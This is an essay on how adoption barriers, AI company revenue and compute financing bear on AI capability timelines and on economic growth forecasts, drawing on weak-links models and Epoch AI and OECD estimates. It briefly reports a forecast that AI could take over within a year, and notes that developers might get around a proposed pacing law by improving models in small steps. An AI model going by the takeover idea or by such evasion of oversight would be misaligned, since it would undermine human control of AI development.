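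AI companies pay for compute with revenue and with money from investors, who expect revenue later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue buys compute, compute makes better models, and better models bring in more revenue. He finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing eightfold a year.

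Adoption barriers can slow this flywheel. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange, names resistance to change in organisations as an obstacle to the company's growth. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the same barrier, but here it threatens the budget for building the next model.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss, mainly because it spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. It has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, to be paid over about two decades. That is more than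 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic can't meet those commitments from savings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, about a seventh of what it has committed. That is enough to get through a few bad quarters, but to meet the commitments in the long run, Anthropic needs firms to buy far more AI than they do now.

Revenue growth slowed in 2026, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. But resistance to change may have had little to do with it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were worse than OpenAI's for a while, and some people attribute the slowdown to the summer. Customers who switch from Anthropic to OpenAI still help fund AI research.

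This revenue depends less on how many firms use AI than on how much each one uses. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Todd's flywheel can therefore keep going for some time with a small group of enthusiastic customers. It could stall if those customers ran out of useful things to do with AI before other firms started to use it heavily.

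#### When investors lose patience

Investors can also stop funding AI before revenue falls. On 5 November 2026, the day METR published its assessment, the Nasdaq Composite index of US shares fell by 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres after the midterm elections. An index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November.

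A fall of this size makes it more expensive for AI companies to raise money, but they can still raise it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. It has to issue shares equal to 5% of the existing ones, or 6.7% if its share price falls by a quarter. A company might accept that to stay ahead of its rivals. But if investors came to believe that firms would never use AI deeply enough to pay for the chips, they might refuse to buy the new shares at any price.

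Even then, the effect on capabilities would take time, because data centres are slow to build. A loss of confidence in 2027 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028 and 2029. The delay could also be moderate. A capability that requires 27 times as much compute as developers have today would arrive in three years if compute triples every year, or in just under five if it doubles. If AI companies automate their research within those three years, the slowdown may come too late to make much difference.

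### Learning from real use

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica says it is unclear how well the estimate applies to more complex work. Developers can train a model on programming problems because tests grade every attempt. But an insurer may not learn that it settled an injury claim wrongly until months later, when the claimant appeals or new medical evidence turns up.

Where feedback comes so late, slow adoption could delay the capability itself. AI is too unreliable for insurers to let it settle disputed claims, and it may stay unreliable because developers never see how its settlements would turn out.

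It might take only one insurer to break this circle. If an AI makes a certain serious mistake in one claim out of 10,000, an insurer with 200,000 claims a year would very probably see it within eight weeks. The developer doesn't need the rest of the industry to adopt AI, but it does need this insurer to use AI deeply, because summarising files doesn't show how well an AI would settle claims.

The insurer would also have to let the developer see its records, and it may refuse for legal or commercial reasons. Mowshowitz mentions data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model when he discusses the company's difficult third quarter.

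AI companies can also get feedback without waiting for firms to adopt their products. They can hire claims handlers to grade the model's answers, or buy recordings of people at work. An insurer's old files show how settlements turned out, although only for decisions its handlers made. These substitutes cost money, and they help least where the result takes years to appear, as in a long lawsuit.

AI research includes both kinds of task. Researchers can quickly test whether a new training method raises a score, but they have no automatic test for which question is worth a year of work. Reviewers for Kapoor and colleagues rejected papers written by AI agents, which suggests that models were still weak at this open-ended part. However, AI companies employ people who can judge such work and correct the models every day. Developers therefore depend less on outside firms for feedback on AI research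 than for feedback on insurance or law.

### Deliberate delays

Some frictions would slow AI companies however widely other firms adopt AI. For example, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that US law should make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A 90-day wait to use the newest model would usually delay the next one by less than 90 days, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the newest model's help, and the work goes two-thirds as fast with the older one. During the wait, researchers would finish what would have taken 60 days with the newest model. The rest would take another 120 days with the newest model, for a total of 210 days, a delay of 30 days.

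Because the waiting period is fixed, the same rule would slow development proportionally more if AI self-improvement became rapid. If the next model needed only 60 days with the newest model's help, it would take 90 with the older one. Researchers would finish just as the waiting period ended, so the newest model would never help build its successor. The rule would add 50% to the development time, compared with 17% at today's speed.

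Developers might get around such a rule by improving their models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger". A rule that applied only to some companies would also help the others catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. In his reading, Anthropic also makes "closing the loop" the core of its business plan and warns that it would lose to rivals if it failed. Without a law, competition gives each company a strong reason not to wait.

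A deliberate delay differs from an insurer's hesitation because it slows capability first. If a law held back the next generation of models by a year, every firm would get them later, including firms that were ready to use them.

### What adoption figures say about timelines

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment led several forecasters to revise their capability timelines. Patel, who in December 2025 expected artificial general intelligence within a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. These forecasters changed their minds because of evidence from inside one AI company, while surveys of ordinary firms showed nothing dramatic.

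Giving the surveys less weight was right. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the share of US firms using AI grew by a factor of only 1.4. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold and its models improved about twice as fast as before. A forecaster relying only on the survey would have missed both changes. Firms also can't adopt unreleased models, so the survey could not have reflected the newest ones.

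Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that a capability is far away. Spending on AI is more informative, because it affects how much compute developers will have in two or three years. If AI companies' revenue stopped growing while their models kept improving, forecasts that assume compute will triple every year would need later dates. Use inside the AI companies is more informative still. If their engineers, who face few of the usual barriers, stopped getting more done with each new model, slow organisations would be an unlikely explanation.

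The surveys matter much more for timelines to an economic effect. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If adoption by US firms kept rising at the pace of the past year, the Census figure would be about 35% by then. Anthropic could have automated its research while almost two thirds of American firms still did not use AI.

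## What adoption barriers do to growth forecasts

If Anthropic automates its research while most American firms still don't use AI, the US economy might keep growing at about 2% a year or might grow much faster. Published forecasts span this range, partly because they treat adoption differently. Some economists assume a speed of adoption and calculate the resulting growth. Others extrapolate from how quickly machines took over work in the past, so their forecasts already include past delays. A third group works out what happens once AI does the work, but leaves open how long firms will take to adopt it.

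### Forecasts for the next ten years

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate starts with the roughly 20% of work in the economy that AI could affect. He assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of that work within ten years, a share taken from the computer vision study that Brookings summarised. This comes to 4.6% of all work. With average cost savings of about 15% on this work, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would rise by about 0.7% in ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

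Adoption barriers explain only part of this low figure. Even if firms automated all of the exposed work instead of 23% of it, the gain would be only about 3% over ten years. Most of the gap between this forecast and the higher ones comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do and how much each use saves.

According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Both estimates are now out of date because they were made in 2024, when the evidence came from early chatbots and AI agents could not yet finish a day's programming by themselves.

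In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) applied Acemoglu's method sector by sector, assuming slow, medium or fast adoption. They estimated that AI would raise labour productivity growth in the United Kingdom by 0.39, 0.97 or 1.27 percentage points a year, respectively. The gains are up to 50% smaller in several other G7 countries, because they have fewer firms in fields such as finance and may adopt AI more slowly.

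| Forecast | Type of productivity | Points added per year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor | Under 0.1 | Under 1% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor | 0.7 | 7% |
| OECD for the UK, slow adoption | Labour | 0.39 | 4% |
| OECD for the UK, medium adoption | Labour | 0.97 | 10% |
| OECD for the UK, fast adoption | Labour | 1.27 | 13% |

Total factor productivity and labour productivity are not directly comparable, because when total factor productivity rises, firms also buy more equipment, which raises output per hour further. If workers receive 65% of national income, a 0.7-point gain in total factor productivity eventually becomes a gain of about 1.1 points in labour productivity. This puts Aghion and Bunel's estimate between the OECD's medium and fast scenarios.

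Labour productivity in the G7 grew by only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to an OECD passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). An extra 1.27 points would roughly triple that. In the same passage's most optimistic scenario, AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and also becomes more capable, so the difference between 0.39 and 1.27 reflects both adoption and capability.

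The OECD also defines adoption strictly. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), in *Miracle or Myth?*, explain that the official surveys ask about regular use in core business functions. The 69% figure from the executives' survey is therefore not comparable with the OECD's adoption path, and it does not show that firms are already ahead of the fast scenario. The ONS found that 35% of British firms with at least ten employees use some AI, but only about 3.5% use it extensively. Regular use in core functions probably lies between these two figures, a range too wide to show which scenario Britain is following.

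### The weak-links formula

Adding up savings task by task works well when the savings are small. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the remaining tasks increasingly determine how much the economy can produce. Jones and Tonetti describe this with a standard formula:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines complete, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, and because this is below one, the inner exponent is negative. If the economy can do an unlimited amount of one task, that task's term in the sum falls to zero, but the other terms still limit output. Total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, which is why they call scarce tasks weak links.

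With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). This works like a journey in several stages. A faster train shortens one stage, and an infinitely fast train removes it, but the traveller still has to get to the station and walk home.

If AI makes a group of tasks free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where *s* is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks accounted for and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of output. Making all cognitive work free would raise output by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

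Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which output rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs to the economy. The formula gives this result if σ is 0.2.

The history of computers supports a low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of business income paid for computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have risen.

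### When freed workers stay idle

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers are spread evenly over ten equally important tasks, and σ is 0.5. AI then makes three of the tasks free, and 30 people lose their work. If they stay idle, output rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43, times its old level. If they instead spread evenly over the other seven tasks and do them as well as the people already there, each of those tasks gets 43% more workers, and output rises to 1.43 × 1.43, or 2.04, times its old level.

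Slow reallocation of workers is therefore a barrier in its own right. Surveys of AI adoption would miss it, because the firms in the example have already automated everything they can.

The table shows the result of making 30% of tasks free for different elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if freed workers stay idle | If half of them move | If all of them move |
|---|---|---|---|
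| 0.2 | 1.09 times | 1.33 times | 1.56 times |
| 0.3 | 1.17 times | 1.41 times | 1.66 times |
| 0.5 | 1.43 times | 1.73 times | 2.04 times |
| 0.75 | 2.92 times | 3.54 times | 4.16 times |

Moving all the workers adds the same 43% in every row, while the direct gain from automation shrinks as the elasticity falls. At an elasticity of 0.3, most of the benefit comes from the freed workers' new work.

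The calculations for software and cognitive work leave this benefit out, because they hold the amount of labour in the other tasks constant. If everyone who had done cognitive work moved to the remaining jobs, output would rise by nearly half under the formula, instead of just under a fifth. That is an upper limit, because people can't change occupations immediately. An accountant who loses her job may need years to get an electrician's licence.

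### Why the slowest adopter can matter most

The same logic applies to whole sectors. In an economy with ten equally large sectors that all depend on one another, again with σ at 0.5, suppose AI makes workers in nine sectors ten times as productive, but the law keeps it out of the tenth. Average productivity rises to 9.1 times its old level, but output rises to only 5.3 times its old level if workers don't change sectors. Output would be higher, at six times its old level, if AI made workers in all ten sectors six times as productive.

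If the government now doubled productivity in the nine fast sectors, output would rise to 6.9 times its original level. If it instead doubled productivity in the slow sector, output would rise to 7.1 times that level. A reform in one lagging sector can therefore raise output more than another generation of AI in all the others.

Letting workers move between sectors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the best allocation of workers and no further improvement in productivity, output is 6.8 times its old level, and 26% of workers are in the slow sector. This is the cost disease that Cowen describes, where slow sectors take up a growing share of the economy.

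The average adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to growth, because the effect depends heavily on which firms use AI. A sector that is slow to adopt AI holds back others only if they can neither import what it produces nor do without it. Electricity supply and construction are good examples, because AI companies need both to build data centres. Slow adoption by film studios would matter much less to the rest of the economy.

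Customers can often switch between firms in the same sector, such as from one insurer to another. If they do, the insurer that adopts AI fastest may matter more for growth than the slowest.

### Two simulations of future growth

The calculations so far describe one-off rises in output. Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and the research improves machines, so firms automate more tasks. In the simulation, people improve by only 0.5% a year at the tasks they still do.

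Firms in this model switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker, without waiting for lawyers or proof of reliability. But Jones and Tonetti fit the model to data on how quickly American firms automated tasks in the past, when they did face such delays. Their slow simulation therefore implicitly assumes that future barriers will be about as strong as past ones.

To measure past automation, the researchers had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

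Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. If that is right, most growth came from using machines for more kinds of work, which is a strong reason to take adoption seriously. But the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

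In the version of March 2026, the two simulations give very different futures:

- **Automation continues as in the past.** Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.
- **The whole economy automates like the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

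Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equations, such as land or energy, stops it.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so it does not describe the current economy. Even in the slow one, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but this takes far more than a century.

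They also give a rule of thumb for whether growth eventually explodes. It does if (0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ))/3% is above one, where *x* is the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year. If σ is 0.3, *x* has to be above 1.75%. The computer industry automated about 4% of its remaining tasks a year, so barriers would have to cut this speed by more than half to prevent an explosion.

The historical figure for private business, 1.7%, is almost exactly at the tipping point. A small measurement error could put it on either side, so the model gives little support to confident claims about whether growth will explode in the distant future. The result that growth accelerates slowly at first is more robust.

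The numbers have also changed between versions. In March 2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited the paper's forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. By 1 May, in Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in 2040 had risen from just under 10% to 13% in the fast simulation, while the slow simulation had hardly changed.

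### Objections to extrapolating from the past

Coey points out that research in this model raises productivity across all tasks and can't be directed at the bottlenecks. Real companies have a strong incentive to direct it there. If a shortage of electricians became the main obstacle to building data centres, electricians' wages would rise sharply, and so would the profit from inventing a robot that could do their work.

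*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this objection with a model in which machines improve at a task as they collect data from doing it. If tasks complement one another, automation keeps spreading until it covers all of them, because machines improve fast enough at the tasks that firms are about to automate. But a rule that forbids AI from doing a task prevents it from collecting the data it would improve from. Research can solve technical bottlenecks, but if the law is the bottleneck, the high price of the task gives companies a reason to lobby for change and the people who do the task a reason to resist it.

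Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of labour. The number of human workers in the model grows by only 1% a year, whereas a company can add digital workers as fast as it can pay for computing power. This would remove the main limit on growth. But Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any automated task, so a digital worker that can do everything is much like their case of full automation. Coey's disagreement with them is about how soon full automation arrives.

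Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, although scarce energy might still limit growth. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for several decades, such as running a kindergarten, caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

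The reply makes a good point, since a chip factory can expand even if kindergartens aren't automated. But the prediction leaves out the steps between robots being able to do a job and the economy using them for it. Even if a robot can rewire a building in 2030, manufacturers still have to produce millions of robots, and building inspectors have to accept the robots' work.

Another weakness, Bayesian Investor notes, is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they contain almost no effect of modern AI. Coey adds that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds itself up while other research does not. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that this omission matters.

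Coey's remaining objection is that the model has either a person or a machine do the whole task, so a better machine never makes a person better at it. But an electrician with an AI that finds the fault can repair more houses, even if no robot can replace her. If this is common, people will improve by more than 0.5% a year at the remaining tasks, and the weak links will get stronger before anyone automates them.

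Jones would accept part of this. He thinks AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that growth could explode, "but slowly". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he uses self-driving cars as an example of slow change. In his essay of the same title, Jones says growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are automated.

### If AI automated only remote work

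Epoch AI estimates much larger gains from automating only the work that people can do entirely from home with a computer. It used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that 34% could be done remotely. It then assumed that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half the people AI displaces move to other tasks. Under these assumptions, US output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10.

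The weak-links formula reproduces the lower figure. With 34% of tasks free and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output rises to 1.5 times its original level if the displaced workers stay idle, 1.9 times if half of them move to the remaining tasks, and 2.3 times if they all do. Jones and Tonetti's estimate assumes almost the same share of automated work, so the difference from their gain of less than a fifth comes mainly from the higher elasticity and from letting workers move.

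Epoch AI considers an elasticity of 0.5 too pessimistic, for two reasons. When roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, output fell by only about 9%, and Epoch AI thinks that drop may have happened mostly because millions of people stopped working. Published estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers also mostly range from 1 to 3, and the true value may be about 4.

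The pandemic is weak evidence that remote tasks can substitute for in-person ones. Accountants who worked from home were still doing accounts, while nurses and lorry drivers went on working in person. This suggests that people can do many office tasks at home, but not that extra accounting can replace nursing. Epoch AI acknowledges this explanation, and replies that if more tasks can be done remotely, automating them would also bring a large gain. That is correct, but if the elasticity of substitution is low, the gain would be closer to a doubling than to a tenfold rise.

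Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers are better evidence, but they measure something different from what Jones and Tonetti need. Firms with more graduates and fewer other workers can reorganise production over many years to suit their staff. The elasticity may therefore be low in the first years after a new AI arrives and higher once firms have reorganised. If so, barriers to reorganisation delay AI's impact both by slowing adoption and by keeping the elasticity low.

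In Epoch AI's data, 34% of tasks can be done remotely, but the five most important tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations. This suggests that most of the work AI could take over is mixed with work it couldn't. A firm would have to split these jobs and combine the remaining tasks into new jobs before it needed fewer people.

The estimate is for an economy where AI is already in wide use, so the growth rate depends on how long adoption takes. Epoch AI calculates that if output doubles within a decade, growth is more than 7% a year, and if it rises tenfold in that time, more than 25%.

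### How growth could explode despite bottlenecks

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, in which discoveries in one field of research make research in other fields more productive. In this second model, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

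The weak-links formula shows how this is possible. Suppose that tasks become free once AI automates them, and that σ is 0.5. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output grows by 30% a year as long as the share of tasks that people still do shrinks by 12% a year. If the workers stay idle, the share has to shrink by 23% a year. With σ at 0.3, the share has to shrink by 17% a year if workers move and 46% if they stay idle. Some bottlenecks always remain in this example, but they shrink fast enough for output to keep growing by 30% a year.

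These speeds are far higher than any in Jones and Tonetti's data, where even the computer industry automated only about 4% of its remaining tasks a year. The example also makes automated tasks free, which exaggerates the gain.

Adoption barriers affect several parts of Davidson and his colleagues' argument, most directly how fast organisations automate research. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, but a drug company has to connect it to laboratory equipment and satisfy regulators that its data are reliable. AI research could therefore accelerate while drug research does not.

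Advances in one field can also take a long time to help another. Researchers at another AI company can use a better algorithm as soon as they read about it, but a better chip design helps them only after a manufacturer has produced the chips, which may require a new factory, building permits and a connection to the power grid. If such delays are long, discoveries still spread from field to field, but each round of the feedback loop takes years.

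Research also needs funding, so low AI sales to firms can weaken the loop even if every AI company has fully automated its own research.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) criticises recent models of very capable AI because they often assume that automated work turns into economic value without friction. It argues that human checking is the ultimate weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee keeps growth finite.

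However, a limit can be very high. With the elasticity σ at 0.5 and displaced workers idle, making 99% of tasks free would raise output a hundredfold. If that took less than 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year, which counts as explosive. With σ at 0.3, output would rise only about sevenfold, and growth would be explosive only if this took less than about seven and a half years. A small permanent bottleneck rules out infinite growth, but whether it rules out explosive growth depends on σ and on how quickly firms automate everything else.

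### When adoption is too fast for workers

Most of these forecasts treat faster adoption as a gain. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) examines a drawback they leave out: displaced workers may have to queue for retraining.

In his model, AI eventually does 35% of labour tasks, however fast firms adopt it. He compares a slow path, where adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a fast one that takes 4.4 years. There are enough instructors, training places and advisers to move about 2.6% of the workforce into new jobs each year. On the fast path, people lose their jobs faster than this, so the queue for help grows, and some give up waiting and retire early or claim disability benefits. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one.

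About 31.5% of the workforce loses its work on either path, so when the share of displaced workers who drop out rises from 8% to 26%, the share of the whole workforce that drops out rises from about 2.5% to 8%. In the earlier example with ten tasks, the lower dropout rate would reduce final output from 2.04 to 1.99 times its old level, and the higher rate would reduce it to 1.88 times. This difference of nearly 6% would fade over the decades as young people entered the labour force with different skills.

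Levy Yeyati calculates how much AI must raise labour productivity for the fast path to be worthwhile. The threshold is 12.0% if one counts only total market output over time, and 7.2% if one also counts the value of free time to people who stop working. He compares these thresholds with gains of 4.1% and 9.4% that he derives from an OECD study. The 4.1% gain is below both thresholds, and the 9.4% gain exceeds only the one that includes free time.

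If the country can retrain twice as many people, the thresholds fall to 5.5% and 3.4%. Levy Yeyati did not estimate any country's actual retraining capacity, so his results are better evidence that this barrier could matter than of how large it is. The results also apply to automation that displaces people, while two thirds of the adopters in the Census supplement used AI only to help their staff.

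Firms have little reason to consider the queue when they decide how fast to adopt, because the losses it causes other people don't appear in their own accounts. On the slow path, each extra worker who loses a job at the busiest time costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, because they have to wait longer. Five years later, an extra job loss costs them 0.46 years of earnings, so a firm that waited would reduce the loss to others.

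If AI's gains are as large as Epoch AI estimates, they would easily pass the thresholds, and a delay would cost the economy far more than it saved. But some of the barriers that frustrate AI companies may leave the economy better off if the gains are only as large as the OECD expects, at least until the economy can retrain people faster.
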